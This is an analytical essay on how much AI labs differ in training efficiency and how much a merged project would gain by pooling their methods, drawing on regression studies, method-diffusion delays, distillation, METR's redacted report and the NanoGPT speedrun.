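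xAI filed a new version, and Lin dismissed that in June, this time for good. xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI senior engineer to reveal secrets about its chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew of any disclosure, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, a point in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

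On that reasoning, a lab will struggle to stop a rival from hiring its staff and asking what they did. A person can remember that an idea works, roughly how much it helps and which alternatives failed. Nobody can remember a whole codebase or dataset, so someone would have to take the files, which can be a crime. The same engineer was also the subject of a criminal case, in which the FBI was trying in February 2026 to prove theft of trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit, according to the lawyer Sarah Tishler in Beck Reed Riden's *sarah tishler quoted in ars technica article about xai v openai lawsuit*. It isn't known how long secrets typically last before they are stolen, because successful thefts leave no public record.

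Once rivals know that something is possible, they may not need an informant to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because one lab's breakthrough shows others that it can be done, and they put effort into repeating it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI previewed o1, the first of them, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

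These delays of four and seven months run from the day the public heard of each result, but the lab may have had the method for much longer. People also remember these cases because someone rebuilt the result, while methods that never leak don't become case studies. Typical delays are therefore probably longer. A user in the LessWrong discussion of mergers guessed that rivals could copy OpenAI's algorithms within 6 to 12 months, but offered no evidence.

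Even a lab that learned everything on the day of a rival's release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't replaced their own research.

Distillation lets a company benefit from a rival's training methods without knowing them. The company collects a large number of answers from the rival's model and trains its own model on them. According to Epoch AI, only about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have obtained 100 billion. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and the compute needed to do well on some narrow tests by much more.

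Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, works less well when the model being trained is smaller. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scores 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%. Distilled models may also do worse on tasks other than the tests their makers had in mind. A lab can't distill a rival's model until that model is available, so the rival can delay distillation by keeping its best model private.

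Distillation makes it harder to judge how much labs know, because it can bring a follower's test scores close to the leader's without giving the follower the leader's methods. In a merger, the follower's gains from distillation are of little use to the leader, which already owns the model the follower copied.

With all these routes combined, the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was about 3 to 6 months behind. The gap varies by task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, ahead of the previous best open-weight model (24%) but well behind the closed ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model that comes close to closed ones on long tasks with software tools but trails them in expert-level science.

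These are delays in capability, which depends on compute as well as methods. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail even if it knew all the leader's methods, so it could be less than 3 to 6 months behind in methods. If it relies heavily on distillation, it could be further behind in methods than that.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic behaves as if it knows valuable things that its rivals don't. It gave METR access to internal data so that METR could judge how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing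 what they covered.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions and send the full version. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a reply of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White 2026). White called the material "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. In a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11.

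The redactions are better evidence than a company's boasts would be, because they made Anthropic somewhat less credible. They are weaker evidence about training methods, because METR was studying the speed of research and the missing passages may concern how Anthropic uses AI in its research or divides up its compute. Anthropic also can't see what its rivals have discovered, so it may be guarding things that OpenAI already knows.

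### The value of a lead

A delay can be converted into effective compute. Suppose the leader's methods improve by a factor of g each year, and every method reaches a follower no more than d years after the leader starts using it. The follower then has everything the leader had d years ago, and since then the leader has improved by g^d. So

A_leader / A_follower ≤ g^d

This is an upper bound because the follower discovers some methods itself in the meantime. The table applies the bound to the two yearly rates estimated earlier, 2.7x and 6x, and to a much faster one.

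| Delay | 2.7x a year | 6x a year | 36x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.4x |
| 6 months | 1.6x | 2.4x | 6x |
| 12 months | 2.7x | 6x | 36x |

The last column assumes progress at twice the 6x pace, which fits two years of improvement into one and gives 36x a year. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. That rate is for capabilities, which also depend on compute, so 36x is an illustration and not an estimate of how fast A is growing.

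If the pace of progress changes during a lead, the gains from each period multiply. Six months at 6x a year followed by six months at 36x a year make a 12-month lead worth about 15x (2.4 × 6). But faster research may also shorten leads. If rivals rebuild methods twice as quickly, a six-month lead at 6x a year becomes a three-month lead at 36x a year, and both are worth 2.4x. Training runs may not shorten as easily, in which case a lead would become more valuable.

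An architecture described in a technical report spreads faster than a private set of training environments, so using a single delay for all methods is a simplification. An average delay, weighted by how much each kind of method contributes to progress, accounts for the difference. Suppose half of progress (on a logarithmic scale) comes from methods that take 3 months to spread and half from methods that take 12. The average delay is 7.5 months, and at 6x progress a year the lead is worth about 3.1x.

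All these figures measure what a follower would gain from the leader's methods. A merged project has those methods from the start, so a follower's gain of 2.4x isn't part of the gain from pooling. That gain depends on how long each rival's methods take to reach the leader, which may well be less time than the leader's methods take to reach its rivals. Epoch AI notes that labs with a lot of compute copy those with less, especially when the smaller labs release open models.

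## How much labs differ in efficiency at equal compute

If every method reached every lab at once, labs would get equally good models from equal compute. Comparing their models at equal compute therefore partly tests the third premise, that labs know different things. Equal efficiency would not disprove the premise, because two labs may use different methods that happen to be equally effective, and a merger could then gain a lot.

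An efficiency gap is more informative, because it sets a floor under the pooling gain. A merged project can always adopt its most efficient member's recipe, so

A_pool / A_1 ≥ A_best / A_1

where A_best is the efficiency of the most efficient lab and A_1 that of the strongest. If the strongest lab leads because it has the most chips, and a rival is twice as efficient, the pooling gain is at least 2. If the strongest lab is also the most efficient, the floor is 1, and the comparison says nothing about what the lab is missing.

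### Separating developers from compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far. The three MIT researchers collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, and many are existing models that were trained further (the leaderboard's 770 models derive from 211 base models). The researchers estimated training compute with the standard formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

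A score can't go above 100%, so they first turned it into log-odds, the logarithm of the score divided by its distance from 100%. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 73% has log-odds of 1, and a score of 88% has log-odds of 2. Then they fitted this formula:

log-odds = constant + β × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect is a bonus shared by all models released in the same period of nine months to a year, and it represents field-wide progress. The developer effect is a bonus shared by all of one company's models, regardless of release date. Mertens and colleagues estimated it for ten named companies, relative to a group of small developers. The remainder is specific to each model.

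The slope β came out at 0.789, so ten times the compute takes a model from, say, 50% to 69%. It also allows a conversion from effects to compute. A small developer that wanted to match a company with a developer effect of v would have to multiply its compute by some factor M, large enough that β × log10(M) equals v. Hence

M = 10^(v/β)

Microsoft's effect, v, is 1.407. Dividing it by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60 (60.5 in the published figures, which are rounded less). The same calculation makes DeepSeek, with an effect of 0.282, 2.3 times as efficient as a small developer. M estimates the ratio of one lab's A to another's, with capability measured by MMLU-Pro.

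The same conversion gives 7.5x for the progress that the whole field shared between early 2023 and late 2024. Nearly all of that gain appeared between the first and second periods, and the effect for the third period is slightly lower than for the second. The formula is probably too crude to follow the field's progress closely. The company factors are more robust, since they hardly changed when Mertens and colleagues replaced the three periods with quarters or a smooth trend.

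### Compute against everything else

To see how much each part of the formula matters, Mertens and colleagues calculated how much it improves the fit, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and developer effects explain 14%, while 47% remains unexplained. Among the 122 models from the ten named companies, compute explains 45%. Developer effects explain up to 34%, depending on which models they included.

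Mertens and colleagues then compared the best models of the first and last periods. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% in the first, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% in the last. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They conclude that scale, not proprietary technology, drives advances at the frontier.

Compute can explain most of the difference between two models simply because it differs so much between them, and this doesn't weaken the argument for pooling methods. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and next to that even a tenfold difference in efficiency looks small. A merger would increase a lab's compute far less. Berg and Ho's chip gain is four to five times, so an efficiency gap of 2x is substantial by comparison. In the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, scale adds 2.9 to the log-odds and the switch from Meta to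 OpenAI adds 0.3, which is equivalent to a bit more than a doubling of compute.

The remainder is more troubling. After adjusting for compute and period, models from one company still differ 41-fold in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, and 186-fold on a test of hard mathematics problems. Some of this is deliberate, since a company that tunes a model for programming will accept a lower score on academic questions. Some of it may be real differences in methods that the formula can't assign to a company, because it gives each developer a single effect for two and a half years. If a lab was three times as efficient as everyone else for six months and then lost its lead, much of that lead would end up in the remainder, and the last section suggested that many leads are about that short.

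### Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Microsoft and Nvidia have the most striking factors in the study, but a government would be more eager to merge other companies. The regression also gives effects for four leading labs, which can be converted into compute factors in the same way. The table shows each lab's factor relative to small developers, and the labs' efficiency relative to Google in three versions of the regression.

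| Lab | Against small developers | Against Google, all 809 models | Against Google, 122 models from named companies | Against Google, the larger half of the 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6.2x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 8.7x | 1.4x | 0.7x | 2.3x |
| OpenAI | 10.5x | 1.7x | 0.8x | 4.0x |
| xAI | 13.4x | 2.2x | 0.8x | 6.6x |

In the full sample, the most efficient of the four is about twice as efficient as the least. When the sample includes only the named companies, Google moves from last place to first. When it includes only the larger models, the gaps triple. The last column is also less reliable than the others because its baseline is Nvidia. The same calculation would make every other company at least 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia at large scale, yet Nvidia is the most efficient company in the full sample.

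Chance alone could produce gaps of this size. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error (the typical size of chance error in an estimate) of 0.692, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.55 to 2.16. That corresponds to a compute multiplier of 0.2x to about 550x relative to small developers. Google's interval is much narrower, at roughly 2x to 19x.

The widest gap in the full sample, between xAI and Google, is 0.263 in log-odds. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.77, about three times the gap. The errors probably aren't independent, since a wrong slope would shift the estimates for all the labs with big models in the same direction. But whatever their correlation, the standard error of the gap can't be smaller than the difference between the two labs' standard errors, which is 0.55, about twice the gap.

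This bound is too weak to settle the comparisons among OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose standard errors are nearly equal. The 41-fold scatter is a better guide for these three labs. If it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a typical model differs from its lab's average by a factor of about 4. Distinguishing a 2x gap between two labs from no gap would then take about 34 models from each lab. Across all the closed labs, the study has only 16 large models whose size and training text come from outside estimates.

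The study doesn't show whether the leading labs differ in efficiency. Someone who already believed that OpenAI was five times as efficient as Anthropic, or the reverse, would have no strong reason to change their mind after reading it.

### Wrong figures for compute

Labs don't publish the size of their closed models or the amount of text they train them on. For these models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect, a website that tracks AI models, and they acknowledge that the figures are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 (4 × 10^27) FLOP, looks far too high, since it is ten times what Berg and Ho give for Grok 3, from the same month.

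An error like that distorts the estimate of a lab's methods. The model's score is fixed, so attributing too much of it to compute leaves too little for the lab's efficiency. With the slope held constant, overstating a lab's compute fourfold understates its efficiency factor fourfold. In the study, GPT-4.5 looks inefficient even by OpenAI's standards. Relative to its own lab's models, it does 1.3 log-odds worse than Llama 2 70B does relative to Meta's, equivalent to a 44-fold loss of compute. If GPT-4.5's true compute was a tenth of the estimate, 0.79 of that 1.3 disappears.

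Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same on the day Kaplan's article appeared and added that many 2026 Claude models used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an example from the study's own period. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reposted a writer's correction to an article, after Anthropic had told the writer that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

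Such errors could be large. Vladimir Nesov, who has long published detailed estimates of labs' training runs on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic first trained Claude Opus 4.x with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, he reworked his numbers on the assumption that the true figure was about 4x lower. That model came out after the study's sample ends, but if outsiders overstated the compute of earlier Claude models by the same amount, Anthropic's factor against small developers would rise from 8.7x to about 35x. That would put it well above the other three labs, unless their figures were equally wrong.

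Mertens and colleagues reran everything without the 16 estimated models and report that scale is still the main source of progress at the frontier. The best remaining model is then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2% and which they put at 10^25.8 FLOP. This figure also has a problem, because it matches a calculation that counts parameters the model leaves idle. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6 × N × D gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP with all the parameters and 3.3 × 10^24, about 18 times less, with only the 37 billion in use.

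That changes the result of the check. In the study's calculation, scale adds 1.5 in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3. With the corrected figure, it adds about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from field-wide progress. Most of the remaining difference would then be attributed to DeepSeek's skill or to the merit of that one model. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3x, the lowest among the named companies, is probably too low for the same reason, though the correction wouldn't apply to its older models without the mixture-of-experts design.

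### Compute that nobody counted

The factors of around 60x for Microsoft and Nvidia probably err in the other direction. Microsoft's best-known models from these years, the Phi series, are small networks trained largely on text written by larger models. The formula counts the compute used to train Phi on that text, but not the compute used to train the larger models and generate the text. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their analysis in 2025 partly because distillation and large amounts of synthetic data involve compute that isn't counted in the final training run.

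Mertens and colleagues tracked the efficiency of small models by finding the smallest model from a named company that scored at least 15%. In early 2023 it was a Google model that took 10^23.1 FLOP to train. By the end of the study period it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction that they attribute about equally to company methods and shared progress. But Nvidia made Minitron by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter network and retraining the rest on 94 billion tokens, and the 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. Nvidia had trained the original network on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 300 times as much.

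Cutting down a big model is useful to a company that needs a cheap small one. But like distillation, it would do little to help a merged project build a model stronger than any that exists, so the project would gain far less than 60x from Nvidia's recipe.

Training data that resembles the test can also inflate an efficiency factor. Including a lot of exam-style questions and answers in the training text will raise a model's MMLU-Pro score more than its general ability. This isn't cheating as long as the test questions themselves are left out, but it will show up as efficiency in a regression.

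Older models allow a comparison that avoids most of these problems. The online comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 with Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023. Each is a family of models that its developer trained at several sizes with one fixed recipe. None of the developers used distillation, trained on text resembling the tests, or hired contractors to write data. Gopher gets the same score as the other two on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind trained it before the Chinchilla correction.

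The comment's author found nothing in DeepMind's paper on Gopher that would obviously explain a tenfold gap. The data may explain it, since DeepMind assembled and filtered its own collection of text, while Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were both trained on a public one called the Pile. Neither of those projects was trying very hard to get top benchmark scores, so this gap, like most of the study's large factors, is between a leading lab and developers with other aims. It was also measured on one test. Still, 10x is in the range the regression gives for leading labs against small developers, and it comes from models whose compute is public.

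### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues excluded 10 reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the study's data don't cover the compute such models use while working out an answer. Adding these models back didn't change the breakdown of the variation in scores. Scale then accounted for somewhat less of the progress at the frontier, but it was still the largest part.

The exclusion is understandable, but it removes what was probably the largest difference between leading labs in the period. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for o1 took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI had spent on pretraining GPT-4o. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which puts o1 above GPT-4.5, a model with a much bigger pretrained network. So a small amount of reasoning training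 improved OpenAI's models more than a far larger pretraining run did.

A lab that knew how to train a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1 in the autumn of 2024 had a very large compute multiplier over one that didn't, at least on tasks where long reasoning helps. It also had to pay more to run the model, since o1 writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. Judging by public releases, the advantage lasted about four months, until DeepSeek released R1. A study that had included reasoning models and allowed each lab's efficiency to change from quarter to quarter would probably have found that OpenAI pulled sharply ahead and other labs soon caught up.

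### The case of Llama 3.1 405B

Before o1's methods had spread, many people thought the leading labs had no important secrets. Their best evidence was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 with a long and detailed report. The report described a conservative design, few new ideas and about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or two and a half months on 16,000 H100s. People thought the leading labs were using roughly the same amount of compute, and Llama was nearly as capable as their models.

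In online discussions that year, sceptics argued that no lab had a big private multiplier, because a lab with one should have been well ahead of Meta at the same compute, and none was. They added that if a smaller lab had found one, the leaders would have adopted it by then. Participants in one exchange agreed that the leading labs seemed to have at most a 2x advantage over published methods. They also noted that many improvements in academic papers vanish at larger scale or don't add to each other, so a long list of promising papers is weak evidence of big hidden gains. The sceptics did allow that o1 might be an exception, since nobody outside OpenAI could yet estimate its value.

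The regression gives them limited support. It puts Meta at 4.8x and OpenAI at 10.5x relative to small developers, a gap of 2.2x. But both depend on outsiders' guesses about how much compute Meta's rivals used. If OpenAI and Anthropic matched Llama 3.1 405B with a quarter of the assumed compute, the gap existed all along but outsiders couldn't see it. Many people now believe that Meta made up for weak methods with extra compute.

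The argument is also only about July 2024, when leading labs were training similar networks on similar web text. Parity then is weak evidence that labs know equally much about reinforcement learning two years later.

### Anthropic and OpenAI since 2025

The best evidence of an efficiency gap between two leading labs is indirect and concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest network until then. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding than OpenAI's, and pressure from rivals helped push OpenAI to build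 GPT-5 by doing as much post-training as it could on a smaller network.

Anthropic was getting better coding performance from less compute, so a merger with Anthropic would have been worth a lot to a lab in OpenAI's position. But on a broader measure, Anthropic's own index, GPT-4.5 scores slightly higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Some of Anthropic's advantage at coding may have come from choosing to work on it rather than from knowing something that OpenAI didn't.

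In December 2026, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but conceded that it can't see their training data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic was arguing for lowering the threshold at which safety rules apply to a developer's models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish said this would probably burden Anthropic more than most other developers, because its strong models use less compute. Anthropic has an interest in being thought efficient, but it made the claim while supporting a rule that would burden it, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the compute figures also has a competitive downside.

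Anthropic gave a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, for most of this year's Claude models. Nesov points out that "most" allows for its largest models to have used more, and he guesses that they did. OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures, so nobody outside the labs can calculate the ratio between the two companies' training compute.

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the scores don't settle how much the labs differ in efficiency. The loss curves don't help either, because the two companies use different units and test texts. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself listed the difficulty of comparing labs among the problems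 with using loss as a shared limit.

If McCandlish is right, and Anthropic also has the strongest models, then the lower bound on the pooling gain is 1, meaning no improvement. A merger would let OpenAI's and Google's chips run Anthropic's training methods, but the chip gain already includes that, because it assumes the merged project uses every chip as efficiently as the leader does. Pooling would improve Anthropic's own methods only if its less efficient rivals have found improvements that it hasn't, and those improvements work in combination with what it already does.

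## What several labs' methods are worth when combined

The size of a lab's lead over a rival does not determine how much it would gain from pooling their methods. Suppose the leader is ten times as efficient as the rival. If the leader already uses everything the rival knows, or something better, the rival's knowledge is nested inside the leader's, and the leader gains nothing from pooling (a gain of 1x), whether its lead is twofold or a hundredfold. Now suppose the rival has also found a way of filtering web pages that multiplies efficiency by 1.5 when added to the leader's recipe. The leader gains 1.5x from pooling, and the rival gains 15x because it also gets the leader's whole recipe. When each lab is ahead on something different, their knowledge is complementary, and even the strongest lab gains.

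Two equally efficient labs could gain a lot or nothing from pooling their methods. Say each has two private methods that each double efficiency, so both labs have an efficiency of 4. If they have the same two methods, the pooled recipe also has an efficiency of 4 and neither lab gains. If they have one in common, the pooled recipe reaches 8 and both gain 2x. If they have none in common, and all four methods work together, it reaches 16 and both gain 4x. These cases look the same from outside, so even perfect data on training compute wouldn't be enough to work out how much Anthropic and OpenAI could gain from pooling.

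Among the labs that publish their methods, none seems to know everything the others know. Muon, the optimiser that DeepSeek used for V4, began as an entry in a public contest, and METR notes that Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 use it too. DeepSeek has also borrowed from OpenAI. A lab that knew everything the others knew would have nothing to borrow. The closed labs may be different. OpenAI or Anthropic may have had an equivalent of Muon before it appeared in the contest, and nobody outside would know.

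### Overlap, substitution and interaction

If the leader lacks some of its rivals' methods, multiplying together the compute multipliers of all the rivals' methods usually overestimates the gain from pooling. The simplest reason is overlap. For example, three rivals may have ten private methods between them, but the leader may have already matched seven, and two of the other three may be the same method, found separately by two rivals. Pooling would then give the leader only two new methods.

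Two methods are substitutes when they do the same job. For example, DeepSeek and Moonshot have both changed the residual connection, through which each layer of a Transformer adds its result to a running total. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) splits the total into parallel streams and limits how the network can mix them, because an earlier version without limits made training unstable. Moonshot's Attention Residuals let a layer weigh the results of earlier layers. The Russian company Yandex adopted Moonshot's version for the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a modified form of DeepSeek's. Suppose one of these methods alone gives a 1.2x gain in effective compute and the other 1.15x. A lab with the weaker one would gain about 1.04x by switching, and a lab with the stronger one would gain nothing.

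A lab that uses the Muon optimiser has little to gain from a rival's expertise with Adam, an older optimiser. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) reports that a small model, after a long training run, had an average test score of 31.88% with Muon and 30.80% with Adam. The paper also introduces a method that lets training adjust the scale of the network's matrices, which added 1.21 points with Adam and 1.10 points with Muon. The gain was similar with both optimisers, so pooling this kind of method would help labs that use either one.

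Methods interact when the value of one depends on the rest of the recipe. Adam makes training Transformers much more efficient, for instance, but as Gundlach and colleagues point out, most of the best LSTMs used simpler optimisers. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two refinements to Muon. On a Transformer with a billion parameters, either one alone lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) to 13.64, and both together lowered it to 13.58. On Gated DeltaNet, which replaces standard attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, each refinement still helped alone, but the gains no longer added up. A leading lab with an unusual architecture might therefore gain less from a rival's methods than the rival does.

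Methods can also be worth more together than separately. To help its models remember more facts from encyclopedia pages, Yandex compared several kinds of training text with simply repeating the pages. Replacing the repeats with questions and answers raised the score by 0.1 points, but mixing the two raised it by 3.2. Mixing the repeats with rewritten pages raised it by 4.6 points, and mixing all three raised it by 6.9. However, several other ways of reworking text that had helped Yandex in small experiments no longer gave statistically significant gains when it combined them, moved them to the intended training set-up or applied them at a larger scale.

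### How much of the product survives

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverting its modern parts one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Going back to the older activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. The factor was 1.44 for the older way of marking word positions and about 2 for the older normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. The learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. Multiplied together, the four changes should have been worth 3.55x.

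Gundlach and colleagues then reverted all four at once and found a gain of only 1.33x. Their totals of 21.7x expected and 7.9x measured also include the step from the LSTM to the early Transformer. Since gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms, and on that scale the measured gain was about two-thirds of the expected gain (ln 7.9 / ln 21.7 = 67%).

They compare the loss to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might perform far worse than a Model T did, because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. So taking one component out of a modern recipe makes the component look more valuable than it is. This matters for a merger, because labs often estimate a method's value by removing it from their own recipe. If a rival finds that its data filter is worth 1.2x, that is the filter's value inside a recipe that researchers tuned around it.

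The two-thirds figure is an unreliable guide to how much of the expected gain a merger would keep. The expected and measured totals both include a gain of about 6x from the Transformer, so the whole loss comes from the four smaller changes. Together, those changes gave 1.33x, only 22% of the expected gain on a log scale. Methods that labs would pool today may be more like these four, since every leading lab already has the Transformer. But the 1.33x comes from comparing curves fitted to many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7x, or 78% of the expected gain. The experiments are also tiny, at around 10^15 FLOP, about 20 billion times less compute than GPT-4's training used.

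*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a gain of about 3.5x from combining three public methods on a network with 165 million parameters. Two of them, normalisation and the newer way of marking positions, are similar to changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The two teams started from different baselines, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the measured gain from combining methods depends on the baseline.

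Patel and Han multiply the separate gains from data and model recipes to get a 44x gain over six years. They also compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 recipe and data, and found a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, which is about 72% of the 44x gain in logarithms. The gap is a bit surprising, because giving each recipe and each dataset a fixed bonus explained 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations they tested. One possible reason is that the bonuses are in test points, and a point may correspond to more compute in one part of the score range than in another.

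### Five methods worth 1.2x

Suppose the leader lacks five rival methods, each worth 1.2x in the recipe it came from, which is the size Amodei calls common. Let s be the share of the gain, in logarithms, that survives combination. Then

pooling gain = (f1 × f2 × f3 × f4 × f5)^s

where each f is a method's multiplier. Multiplied together, the five are worth about 2.5x. If s is two-thirds, the pooling gain is about 1.8x. The table varies the list of missing methods and the share that survives.

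| What the leader lacks | Simple product | 22% survives | Two-thirds survives | 78% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five methods worth 1.2x | 2.5x | 1.2x | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| Four worth 1.2x and one worth 2x | 4.1x | 1.4x | 2.6x | 3.0x |
| Two worth 1.2x, because it already has the other three | 1.4x | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.3x |

The discount is only illustrative, because it comes from a handful of small experiments on public methods. There is no reason to expect a lab's 2026 reinforcement learning environments to lose the same share of their gain as a 2020 activation function. A single exponent is also crude, since substitution can eliminate one method's gain and leave another's untouched. But unless the share that survives is very low, the combined gain depends more on which methods the leader lacks than on the exact discount. With two-thirds surviving, five 1.2x methods give a gain of 1.8x.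 Replacing one of them with a 2x method raises the gain to 2.6x, while a leader that has already matched three of the original five would gain only 1.3x.

### Evidence that gains stack

Small gains from many people can add up to a large one. The best public record of this is the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up.

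METR also sorted the records by the source of the main idea. Ideas contributors took directly from papers or software libraries gave a combined 6.7x, ideas they adapted substantially gave 3.0x, and ideas they invented for the contest gave 1.6x. So about 20x of the 31x came from combining other people's methods in one recipe, which is roughly what a merged project would try to do.

The contest doesn't contradict the discount, though. Contributors measured each record against the previous one, with all the earlier improvements in place, so the gains multiply by construction. Nobody knows what each idea would have been worth alone. As METR points out, ideas that failed to combine never became records.

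The contest also started from a fairly simple recipe. The first 20 records, nearly all of which used imported or adapted ideas, cut the time to about 3 minutes by January 2025, a 15-fold gain. The next 57 records gave only another 2.1-fold gain, an average of 1.3% each. A lab with a simple recipe can gain a great deal from other people's methods, but the strongest lab is probably closer to the contest's later stages, when each record added little.

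*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes 16 of the later changes. Most came from the post's author, a hobbyist who had been looking at language models for six months, and the rest from other contributors, including the company Hive AI. By the author's rough estimates, the changes saved 28 seconds in total, and the largest saved about 4. The record fell by about 35 seconds, so there is no sign that the changes reduced each other's savings. But some of them would be hard to use elsewhere. One saved about 1.5 seconds by changing the number of certain adjustable values from 64 to 56 or 72, possibly because this suits how the chips read memory.

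*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach's analysis of the contest, gives fairly encouraging evidence that the improvements carry over to larger models. The contest has a second track for a larger model, and most of the progress there came from adopting the small track's improvements in essentially one step. The gains were similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the small model. But Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some of the tricks aren't likely to scale.

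Another public project, nanochat, has adopted methods from the speedrun. It is a compact program for training small models, run by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In January 2026 he said that he could train a model that beats GPT-2 for about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Much of that drop comes from cheaper chips, but he added that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun.

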